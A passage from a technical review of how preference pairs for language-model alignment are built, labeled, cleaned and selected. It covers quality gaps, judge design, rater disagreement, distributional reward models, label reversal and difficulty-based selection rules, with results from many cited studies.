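He et al. varied the quality gap between the two responses in a pair while holding the prompts, the number of pairs and the training method constant. A language model scored responses from 0 to 9. Gaps of 2 or 3 points gave the best average over six benchmarks, 1.3 points ahead of gaps of 1 and 5.4 ahead of gaps of 4 or more. Absolute quality mattered more than the gap. With the distribution of gaps held the same, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat those whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points.

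Together, these findings lead them to recommend moderate gaps between good responses. But when they applied their changes one after another, restricting the gap added only 0.45 points, while raising the chosen response's score added 1.36. Their scores don't measure irrelevant differences, so the results can guide the choice of gap but can't confirm that a pair differs in only one respect.

Mohsin and colleagues use pairs with a range of gaps. Their margin-stratified sampling draws 45% of pairs from those at least 0.30 apart on the judge's scale, 30% from those between 0.15 and 0.30 apart, and 25% from those less than 0.15 apart. This ensures that subtle pairs are included while keeping the average gap at 0.244, higher than uniform sampling would give. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, this stage of training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 66.1% to 69.8%, or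 about six more correct answers out of 150. The repaired solutions may have contributed as much to this gain as the sampling did.

### Judges that look for the difference that matters

When a designer can't control the pair, a better judge might at least identify which differences matter. *RightDiff* trains a judge to work in four stages. The judge lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into a rubric for that pair, compares the responses on each criterion, and names a winner. Factual errors, faulty reasoning and failures to follow instructions are material, but length and decoration are immaterial unless the user asked for them.

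A large Qwen model generated the training data, writing its rubrics from the list of differences without seeing the responses. This made it harder to invent criteria to justify a first impression. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge only when it picked the right winner, and the reward was proportional to how well its differences and criteria matched reference evidence. A cap on the number of claims kept the judge from listing everything.

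Training an 8-billion-parameter judge only to name the winner raised its RewardBench score from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered its score on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to content over style, from 73.5% to 71.8%. The share of correct verdicts it reached without the right evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. Training with the full reward produced scores of 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, and that share fell to 5.1%. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by DPO on the judge's labels raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 36.2% to 42.5%, compared with 41.5% using labels from a conventional reward model. The proprietary judges in the comparison date from 2024, so the results don't show how this judge compares with current ones.

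Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem and supervised each criterion separately. A second model judged one criterion at a time, without access to the final verdict, and could call a tie. Training the judge only on which response won overall raised its final accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered its accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. Adding the per-criterion supervision raised both, to 76.7% and 65.8%. The improved judge still gets about a third of individual criteria wrong, so it can screen constructed pairs but can't confirm that they differ in only one respect.

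### A procedure for dataset builders

The evidence supports the following procedure, though no study has tested all of it together.

1. Describe the target difference in one sentence, and list what must stay the same, including length, layout, tone and all other facts. To check the description, give it to two people with 20 handmade pairs and see whether they independently pick the same winners.

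2. Sample answers from the policy and find out how often it makes the mistake in question. If it almost never does, choose another target. If it does, use its flawed answers as rejected responses, and insert errors artificially only where real ones are too rare.

3. Change one thing. Ask the reviser for that change alone and tell it to copy the rest, then update any later passage that depends on it. Compare the two texts with a program, and discard pairs with edits outside the intended passages or a large change in length.

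4. Confirm that the change made the intended difference. Use a calculation, a software test or an expert where possible, and otherwise a judge that sees both orders. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) adds two useful checks: whether the quality gap really comes from the intended criterion, and whether the chosen response is good in its own right rather than merely less bad.

5. Look for habits that give away the label. Train a simple classifier to guess the chosen response from length, headings, emojis and similar features, without access to the meaning. If it does clearly better than 50% on new pairs, have the reviser rewrite both responses, preserving the flaw in one, or balance the direction of the edits as *EAVer* does.

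6. Include several sizes of gap, with a fixed share for the subtle ones. Have new raters judge a sample of the closest pairs, and remove that group if their verdicts are no better than chance.

7. Match the loss to the data. APO-zero suits chosen responses that are better than the policy's usual output, and APO-down suits worse ones. During a small trial run, track the chosen responses' probabilities on held-out pairs, and read fresh samples for signs that the policy has overshot, like the model that turned every word into a heading.

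8. Train a second policy on the same number of ordinary pairs, sampled from the policy and labeled by a judge, and compare the two on new prompts. Test for shortcuts as well. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) inserts small blue diamonds into responses and can delete them without changing another word. A model that has learned the right difference should score a response the same with and without them. *DynaCF* (2026) makes similar changes to surface features with fixed rules instead of a language model, which avoids adding a reviser's style to the test.

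## Whether a subtle label is an error, a disagreement or information

A designer who makes one deliberate change to a response knows in advance which version should win. With sampled pairs, the raters' votes are usually the only evidence of which response is better, and a close vote has several possible causes. Some raters may have made mistakes, they may want different things or have no preference, or they may share a slight preference that a handful of votes can't reveal. Dropping close pairs loses little information if their labels are mostly errors and guesses, but it loses more if the raters meant what they chose.

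### Ten raters, five votes each way

Suppose ten raters compare a two-sentence answer with a two-page answer to the same question, and five choose each. All ten may be indifferent and picking at random, or five may always want brevity and five always want detail. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases the same way, but asking the same raters again can distinguish between the two cases.

If the ten people answered again after forgetting their first answers, committed raters would all repeat their choice. Indifferent raters would repeat it about half the time, and the chance that all ten did so is about one in a thousand. More generally, let $p_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ chooses the longer answer, and suppose that these probabilities average one half across $n$ raters. The expected share of raters who repeat their choice is

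$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2\big] = \frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The variance, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, is 0 if everyone is indifferent and 1/4 if everyone is committed, so the repeat rate runs from 50% to 100%. With one vote per person, only the average of the $p_i$ affects the result, so the developer can't detect the factions by buying more votes from new raters.

A dataset that records who gave each label can also reveal individual preferences, because someone who wants brevity will repeatedly choose the shorter response. In MultiPref, a public dataset, 189 people labeled about 225 pairs each. That is enough to estimate how often each person chooses the shorter response to within about seven percentage points.

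The difference matters because training exaggerates small majorities. If six raters in ten want detail, the odds of the long answer can grow 58-fold with $\beta$ at 0.1, as calculated earlier, so a policy that initially wrote each answer half the time would end up writing the long one 98% of the time. This does little harm if the raters hardly cared, but if they had strong preferences, four users in ten would almost never get the answer they wanted.

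Few datasets contain repeated questions. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where a rater had given the same response scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no opinion in 25 of these cases and formed one on the spot in 14. One rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers picked these cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. The cases also involve scores for single responses rather than choices between two.

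Repeating a question can't show why a consistent rater disagrees with others. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each will repeat their own answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that clearer instructions are the remedy for this kind of disagreement, whereas a real difference in values may justify tailoring responses to different people.

### Votes from ten reward models

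Developers rarely ask raters to judge a pair twice, so some use models to look for bad labels. *Secrets of RLHF Part II* trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogues and averaged their score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the rejected response scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained on the opposite label.

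To check the gaps, they sorted the validation pairs by gap, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again. They also split the training set into tenths by gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth.

| Average score gap | GPT-4 agreed with the original label | Reward model trained only on such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.4% | Worse than chance |
| Near zero | 54.4% | About 50% accurate |
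| Highest | 95.6% | Accurate, but not the best group |

When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest tenths, the same pairs became useful training data. They concluded that most of these labels were wrong.

The result for the highest group shows that a wide gap does not necessarily make a pair informative. The reward model picked up superficial patterns from the pairs in this group, and its validation loss rose. In the pair about a singer's home address, for instance, the chosen response begins with "No" and the rejected one with "Yes", so a model could rank them correctly without learning anything about privacy. The ten models' estimates of the gap also varied most at the two extremes.

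However, the results for the lowest group don't prove that its labels were mistakes. Suppose every label is sincere, but three quarters of the raters want detail and one quarter want brevity. Reward models trained on the mixture would learn to prefer detail, and the pairs labeled by the raters who want brevity would get negative gaps. A model trained only on those pairs would match about 25% of the whole population's labels, and reversing the labels it was trained on would raise this to 75%. If GPT-4 also favored detailed responses, it would disagree with the minority's labels too. The lowest group would then look much as it does in the table, even though none of its labels were mistakes.

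The study's validation results fit both readings. The uncorrected reward models scored higher on the original human labels than those trained on reversed or softened labels. The corrected models were steadier and did better overall on GPT-4's labels and on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the uncorrected models had fitted noise, but the same pattern would also appear if GPT-4 and some of the crowdworkers used different criteria to choose between responses.

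### Why raters disagree

*Diverging Preferences* looks instead at the raters' individual labels, which Zhang and colleagues obtained for two existing datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. For about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, the researchers worked out each rater's preference from the difference between their scores for the two responses.

A pair counted as divided if raters favored opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. The 11% and 15% given earlier include only pairs with significant preferences on both sides. Random error could produce many split votes. If four raters each independently picked the better response 80% of the time, they would disagree on 59% of pairs.

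The researchers therefore read samples of divided pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
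| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than rater error. Only the last row clearly involves something a rater could get wrong, and even there, two people may notice the same error but differ over how much it matters. Oprea and Bâra, by contrast, treat raters' different tastes in style as noise that makes the training signal less reliable.

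The taxonomy is weakened by the fact that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement without asking the raters. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so someone looking for a reason why raters disagreed will usually find one. Three of the researchers independently sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a kappa of just under 0.6). The categories are plausible, but asking the raters the same questions again would have given better evidence that they really held these preferences.

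Whatever the cause, standard reward models don't detect the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small score gap could identify divided pairs, those with significant preferences on both sides. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random divided pair as more divisive than a random other pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA scored 0.40. If anything, the divided pairs had slightly larger gaps, so a filter that looks for gaps near zero will miss many of them.

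Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't help, probably because the model has to judge a new pair by features such as length. If raters usually prefer longer answers, the model will confidently favor the longer one even when people would disagree about the pair.

An AI judge has the same problem. A language model picked a winner in 76% of the MultiPref pairs that strongly divided raters and in 73% of the pairs on which raters agreed. When raters were divided between a response that complied and one that refused, the model chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Labels from such a judge can look clean because they consistently favor one side.

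Jiang and colleagues found that automatic scores matched human ratings less closely when responses were similar in quality and, separately, when people disagreed about the responses. The first drop is hard to interpret because correlations tend to shrink when scores cover a narrower range.

### Reward models that predict a spread of judgments

A single score can't record that half the raters loved a response and half disliked it. A distributional reward model instead predicts how judgments of a response will vary. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, each response has a normal distribution of rewards with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two responses, A and B, is then also normally distributed:

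$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\;\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for raters' tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, it rises with the share of raters who called the pair a tie. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model learns to match its predicted share of each label to the raters' share. It was as accurate as Bradley–Terry at picking the preferred response, and its AUROC for finding divided pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicted the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These results are improvements, but the models still miss many divided pairs.

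Pairwise votes alone provide too little information to fit such a model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves every predicted vote unchanged. For example, a 60/40 split fits a gap of 0.36 between the means with standard deviations of 1, or a gap of 3.6 with standard deviations of 10. Bradley–Terry has no separate term for the spread, so it can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

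Their remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether it clears a low bar $\tau_1$ and a high bar $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of clearing them, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the points on a standard normal curve with those probabilities below them. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

With the bars at 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, a response that 84% of raters place above 3 and 16% place above 4 has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the shares are 63% and 37%, the mean is still 3.5 but the standard deviation is 1.5. A normal curve can't represent two opposed factions because it has only one peak. If half the raters give the response a 5 and half give it a 2, half of them place it above both bars, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ are equal and the formula divides by zero.

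With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, the extra labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% for Bradley–Terry to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But Fang and colleagues took the labels from another reward model or from AI judges, so some of the gain probably came from what those models had already learned about quality. On PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 56.3% with labels from the other reward model. With training data from HelpSteer3, accuracy rose on both benchmarks.

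A more flexible model can represent two groups of raters who disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from image generation to gradually turn random noise into a reward. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 possible rewards, which can form several clusters. This flexibility is useful because 28% of responses in HelpSteer2 had individual helpfulness ratings that fell into separate clusters.

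The model's predictions followed human disagreement to some extent. They formed separate clusters for 55.5% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart, and for 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. But they also formed separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were within one point of each other. For helpfulness, the predictions were closer to the real ratings than a baseline that gave every response the dataset's overall distribution. For correctness, the baseline was closer on two of three measures.

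Predicting the spread helped most in deciding when not to trust a comparison. Leaving out the 30% of pairs with the most uncertain verdicts raised accuracy on one helpfulness test from 80.8% to 88.1%. When the model had to choose a response every time, penalizing responses with widely spread rewards improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) fine-tunes AI judges to predict the full distribution of human judgments instead of one correct label. But if each person rated a response only once, even a perfect prediction can't show whether the ratings vary because groups of people consistently disagree or because individual raters are inconsistent.

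### Why reversing labels helps in one study and not in another

Reversing suspect labels helped in the ten-model study but made no difference when Gao and colleagues tried it on the hardest 40% of Argilla's pairs. Part of the reason is that reversing a set of labels that is half wrong leaves it half wrong. If GPT-4's judgments are taken as correct, reversing the lowest group in the ten-model study would raise the share of correct labels from 16% to 84%, while reversing the near-zero group would lower it from 54% to 46%. Gao's 40% probably included both mostly mislabeled pairs and near-ties. In Anthropic's data, only about a quarter of the pairs had negative gaps, so a cut at 40% would have included many near-ties. Argilla's labels also appear to be cleaner, which would leave fewer errors to correct.

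Wang and colleagues trained a reward model and mainly measured how accurately it ranked pairs, while Gao's team trained a policy with DPO and measured the quality of its answers. Reversing a label won't make a calculation easier if it is too hard for a small policy.

A third study, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), helps to separate these explanations by comparing 13 ways of cleaning preference data. One was based on the ten-model method, but with eight reward models. Others used votes from six public reward models. After removing or reversing the suspect pairs, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

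| Suspect pairs | Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Lowest average gaps | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest average gaps | Reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Most of the six models reject the label | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of the six models reject the label | Reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
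| All six models reject the label | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six models reject the label | Reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

On Anthropic's data, reversing the labels with the lowest gaps made the policy worse than no cleaning. Yeh and Li tried reversing 10% to 40% of the pairs and reported the best result, so reversing too many pairs doesn't explain the failure. The training method is a likelier explanation, since the data and the selection method were close to those of the ten-model study. But it can't fully explain the failure, because policies trained by reinforcement learning on the corrected reward models had also improved. Training a reward model and a DPO policy on the same reversed labels would be a better test.

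Removing pairs beat reversing them in nine of the twelve comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that most of the six models had rejected. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Raters may have no real preference between responses to such prompts, and reversing an arbitrary label only produces another one. Some of the other rejected labels were correct.

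When all six models disagreed with a label, reversing it worked about as well as removing it, and better on Anthropic's data. This fits the arithmetic, since reversal is worthwhile only when nearly all the suspect labels are wrong. But both methods roughly halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF, which suggests that individual results are unstable.

A single AI judge was less useful than the majority vote of six models for finding close pairs to remove. When both responses were equally harmful, the judge still had to choose one, so it kept about half of these pairs by chance. The six models tended to split their votes on such pairs, which made removal more likely.

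### What to do with each kind of label

If an independent check shows that a label is wrong, the developer should correct it. A pharmacist can settle the paracetamol question, and a calculation can settle the average-speed problem. Without such a check, removing the pair is usually safer than reversing its label.

If raters are indifferent, the label should be a tie or close to 50%. More votes would only confirm this at greater expense. Softening the label may not help much either, since it had almost no effect on a group of near-tied pairs in the ten-model study.

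Softened labels don't work well for factions among raters, because they give both responses the same score and don't teach the model which faction prefers which response. The developer can instead record who gave each rating and train a separate score for each faction, or add the relevant preference to the prompt. For example, adding "answer briefly" makes the short response clearly better. When factions disagree about a refusal, the developer may need to set a rule instead of following the vote.

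Discarding inconsistent raters can shift the result in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

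More votes are the answer only when all raters share the same slight preference. Asking each rater the same question twice won't reveal that preference. If every rater has a 55% chance of choosing the better response, they will repeat their choices 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent raters. Predicting disagreement could help decide where to spend the annotation budget. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found a moderate correlation between the actual variation in ratings and the variation predicted from the item alone, and suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide people. However, its models often underestimated disagreement on the most polarizing items.

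Before paying for hundreds of votes on each pair, a developer could choose 200 close pairs and ask one of each pair's original raters to judge it again. This would estimate the repeat rate to within about seven percentage points. At PRIMEAPE's $5 per judgment, it would cost $1,000, about a quarter of the cost of settling a single 55/45 pair.

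## Why opposite selection rules both report gains

Asking raters twice can show what the label on a close pair means, but not whether a model will learn anything useful from it. Training experiments should settle that, but their results seem to contradict each other. Gao's team got better models by leaving out the pairs that are hardest for a model. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained models on only the hardest tenth of pairs and also reported gains.

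### The argument for the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues score each pair by its implicit reward gap, $\Delta$, which is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. They compute these rewards using a version of Llama 3 8B that has already had preference training, with the same model before that training as the reference. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest $\Delta$.

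Their argument is about the size of each training update. For one pair, the length of DPO's gradient is

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\| = \sigma(-\Delta)\,\|\nabla_\theta \Delta\|$$

The first factor is the pair's weight in the update, which is 0.5 when the gap is zero and falls towards zero as the gap widens. The researchers therefore expect the model to learn more from small-gap pairs. They also expect these pairs to carry the most information, because the model's uncertainty about which response is better, measured by entropy, is highest when the gap is zero.

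Gao and colleagues measured difficulty by validation loss, which is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, a function of the same gap. The first factor in the gradient formula equals $1-e^{-\text{loss}}$, so it rises with the loss. Gao and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that the pair is too hard, while the other team interprets it as potential for learning.

| Gap $\Delta$ | Gradient weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ | Validation loss | Entropy |
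|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 3.05 | 0.19 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

With a single scorer, sorting by smallest gap and sorting by highest loss give the same list. Gao's team kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, so Qi's tenth would lie entirely in the half that they threw away. (They averaged the loss over three scorers, which could change the order slightly.)

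### What the gradient argument leaves out

The table also shows that the gradient weight keeps rising as the gap falls below zero, which happens when the scorer prefers the rejected response. Qi's team set negative gaps aside as undesirable and argued only for gaps of zero or more. But their rule ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it selects the pairs with the most negative gaps first. Their entropy argument doesn't support this, since entropy is as low at −3 as at 3. If one of these pairs is mislabeled, its large gradient pushes the model in the wrong direction.

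Every pair in the subset could easily have a negative gap. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to score the pairs in five open datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the scores agreed with the label on only 70 to 80% of pairs. If Qi's scorer disagreed with labels that often, 20 to 30% of the gaps would be negative, more than enough to fill the lowest tenth.

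The gradient weight also depends on the model being trained, not on the scorer. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight regardless of the scorer's gap. That gap matters only if it predicts which pairs the model will be slow to learn. Finally, the second factor, $\|\nabla_\theta\Delta\|$, is missing from the argument. When two responses are nearly identical, their gradients mostly cancel, so a pair with a small gap can also produce a small update.

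The rule may still work in practice even though the argument for it is weak. The experiments are better evidence of whether it does.

### Results on four datasets

Qi and colleagues used SHP, which contains 385,000 human preferences, and three datasets with automatically generated labels: Skywork (77,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000). They first trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and tested them on RewardBench. Its Chat-Hard part contains trick questions and subtly different responses, and its Reasoning part covers mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy in percent.

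| Dataset | Part of RewardBench | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Chat-Hard | 63.4 | 51.6 | 60.4 |
| SHP | Reasoning | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| SHP | Total | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | Chat-Hard | 77.9 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Skywork | Reasoning | 61.4 | 63.4 | 83.5 |
| Skywork | Total | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Chat-Hard | 64.3 | 59.8 | 60.3 |
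| UltraFeedback | Reasoning | 69.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Total | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | Chat-Hard | 71.0 | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| RLHFlow | Reasoning | 69.9 | 75.6 | 77.2 |
| RLHFlow | Total | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

The paper reports that the subset beat the full set in more than 67.5% of cases. In its table of reward-model results, however, the subset did better in 11 of 20 comparisons (55%), including those for Chat and Safety. The full set had the higher total on three of the four datasets and scored higher on Reasoning in all four.

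The rule looks better against a random tenth of the data, with a higher total on all four datasets. The selected labels also can't be mostly wrong, because the reward model would then have done worse than chance, like the one trained on the lowest-gap pairs in the ten-model study. Qi's subset produced a useful reward model, so Qi's scorer must have been wrong about many of the pairs it ranked lowest.

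The most extreme pairs may be an exception. On SHP, keeping only the lowest 5% of the data gave a total of 62.8%, and adding the next 5% raised it to 70.6%. From there to the full set, the total stayed between 69.8% and 71.1%. The low first result probably wasn't caused by too little data, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice the number in Skywork's successful tenth. Label errors concentrated among the most negative gaps would explain it, but a comparison with a random 5% would make this more certain.

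On Skywork, the selected tenth scored nine points higher than the full set on Chat-Hard but 22 points lower on Reasoning. The random tenth did almost as badly on Reasoning, so most of that loss came from discarding 90% of the data, not from the choice of pairs. The choice mattered more on RLHFlow, where the random tenth scored nearly six points higher than the selected one.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench's mathematics items, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box while the rejected one puts it after a heading. A reward model can score well on these items by learning to prefer boxed results, so some of the full set's advantage in Reasoning may come from a formatting cue that the smaller subsets didn't teach.

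For DPO, the team trained a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-4o judged its answers on AlpacaEval 2. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random 10% | Method credited to Gao's team, 10% | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
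| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

The pairs with the smallest gaps beat the random tenth by about one point on every dataset. Raw win rates showed the same order, with leads of 0.8 to 2.0 points. Any one of these differences could be chance, but their consistency is some evidence of a real effect.

### How the two studies differ

The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. On Skywork, a random tenth beat the full set by 1.5 points, so more than half of the rule's 2.4-point gain over the full set came from training on less data. Training on the full set takes ten times as many steps, and settings that work for the shorter run may not work for it. A gain is evidence for a selection rule only if the rule also beats a random subset of the same size.

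The two teams also keep different shares of the data, 10% for Qi's and 50 or 60% for Gao's. This may explain why the method credited to Gao's team did so poorly in the table. The easiest tenth probably contains many pairs like the toddler's babble one, from which a model learns little. Qi's description of the method also mentions reward-model uncertainty and matches Selective DPO only loosely. The comparison would have been fairer if each rule had kept the share its designers recommend.

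But the share of pairs kept can't explain everything. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) selected from the opposite end, keeping the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs with the largest gaps. With several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, they gained 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 over training on the full set. They reason that random label errors shrink the differences a model learns, and that such errors are less likely to reverse the label of a pair with a large gap.

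A difference in capacity is an unlikely explanation, because Gao's models had 7 to 9 billion parameters in the main experiments and Qi's policy had 8 billion. Qi's reward models had only 2 billion, so if hard pairs exceed what a small model can learn, training on them should have hurt these models most. Yet they performed better when trained on the hardest tenth of pairs than on a random tenth. This counts against the capacity argument, at least for reward models and for pairs that an outside scorer finds hard.

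The choice of judge doesn't explain much either. Gao's team used a reward model as the judge in their analysis, but they also reported gains on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark Qi's team used. Response length could still have influenced both sets of results. The pairs that Qi's rule selected from Skywork were about 7% longer than average. Selecting the longest tenth of pairs gave a RewardBench total of 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 75.9% for Qi's rule, so length alone accounts for at most about a quarter of the rule's gain over random selection.

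The more important difference between the scorers is the data they were trained on. Gao's scorers were copies of the model to be trained, each tuned on half of the same dataset. A high loss meant that the model hadn't learned to rank that pair from the rest of the dataset, as you would expect if the label were wrong or unusual. Qi's scorer was trained on other preference data. A small gap meant that the pair's label conflicted with the preferences of an outside model, and the pair might well contain something that model hadn't learned.

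Changing the outside model made little difference. Scorers from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Tülu 3 families led to RewardBench totals of 75.9%, 74.9% and 75.0% on Skywork. Deng and colleagues also found that the implicit gaps from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters correlated strongly. Nobody seems to have tried swapping the scorers, so that Qi's rule uses scorers trained on the dataset itself and Gao's rule uses an outside one.

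### The label's gap and the model's gap

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for two quantities. The external gap is how much better one response is than the other, as scored by a reward model or a rater. The implicit gap is how far a policy has learned to favor the better response. A pair can have a large external gap and a small implicit one, as in the average-speed problem when the model can't yet solve it.

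Implicit and external gaps are only weakly related. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found pairs with large positive implicit gaps whose external gaps ranged down to strongly negative values. Both Pang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues varied the external gap and found that small gaps did poorly. Their findings don't contradict Qi's results, because a pair with a small implicit gap may still have one response that is plainly better.

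Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two gaps into one score:

$$M = \underbrace{|r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)|}_{\text{external gap}} - \underbrace{|\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)|}_{\text{implicit gap}}$$

The score is high when a reward model gives the two responses clearly different rewards and the policy hasn't yet learned that difference. In an early test, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores worked better than selecting pairs by the reward model's gap or the policy's gap alone, for both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

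The absolute values keep out many wrong labels. In one pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy favored the right one by 5.5. With signed gaps the score would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and this mislabeled pair would enter the training set. With absolute values it is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues selected the top tenth of pairs by each version of the score and asked GPT-4 to judge them again. GPT-4 agreed with the labels noticeably more often for the pairs selected with absolute values. Qi's rule has neither protection, because it uses signed gaps and no external gap.

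Deng's method requires both gaps to be large. It converts each gap into a probability that the label is right and combines them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two sources at 0.8 give 0.94, but one at 0.8 and one at 0.3 give only 0.63, so one doubtful source moves a pair far down the ranking. This protects well against label errors, but it also removes pairs with clear labels that the small scoring model hasn't learned. Huang's score favors those pairs.

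If wrong labels spoil small-gap pairs, those pairs should be more useful when the labels are consistent. An older experiment fits this prediction. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sampled eight responses to each prompt from a Llama-3-8B policy and selected from the 28 possible pairs before labeling them. Without a label, neither response is the chosen one, so the gap has no sign and the smallest gaps are close to zero. A reward model, PairRM, then labeled the selected pairs.

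Training on pairs with the smallest gaps worked best, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest gaps. In the smallest-gap groups, the policy's ranking agreed with PairRM's label only 54 to 55% of the time, which is close to chance, so the policy still had something to learn from them. Over three rounds of sampling and training, the smallest-gap rule kept improving the policy, while random selection eventually made it worse.

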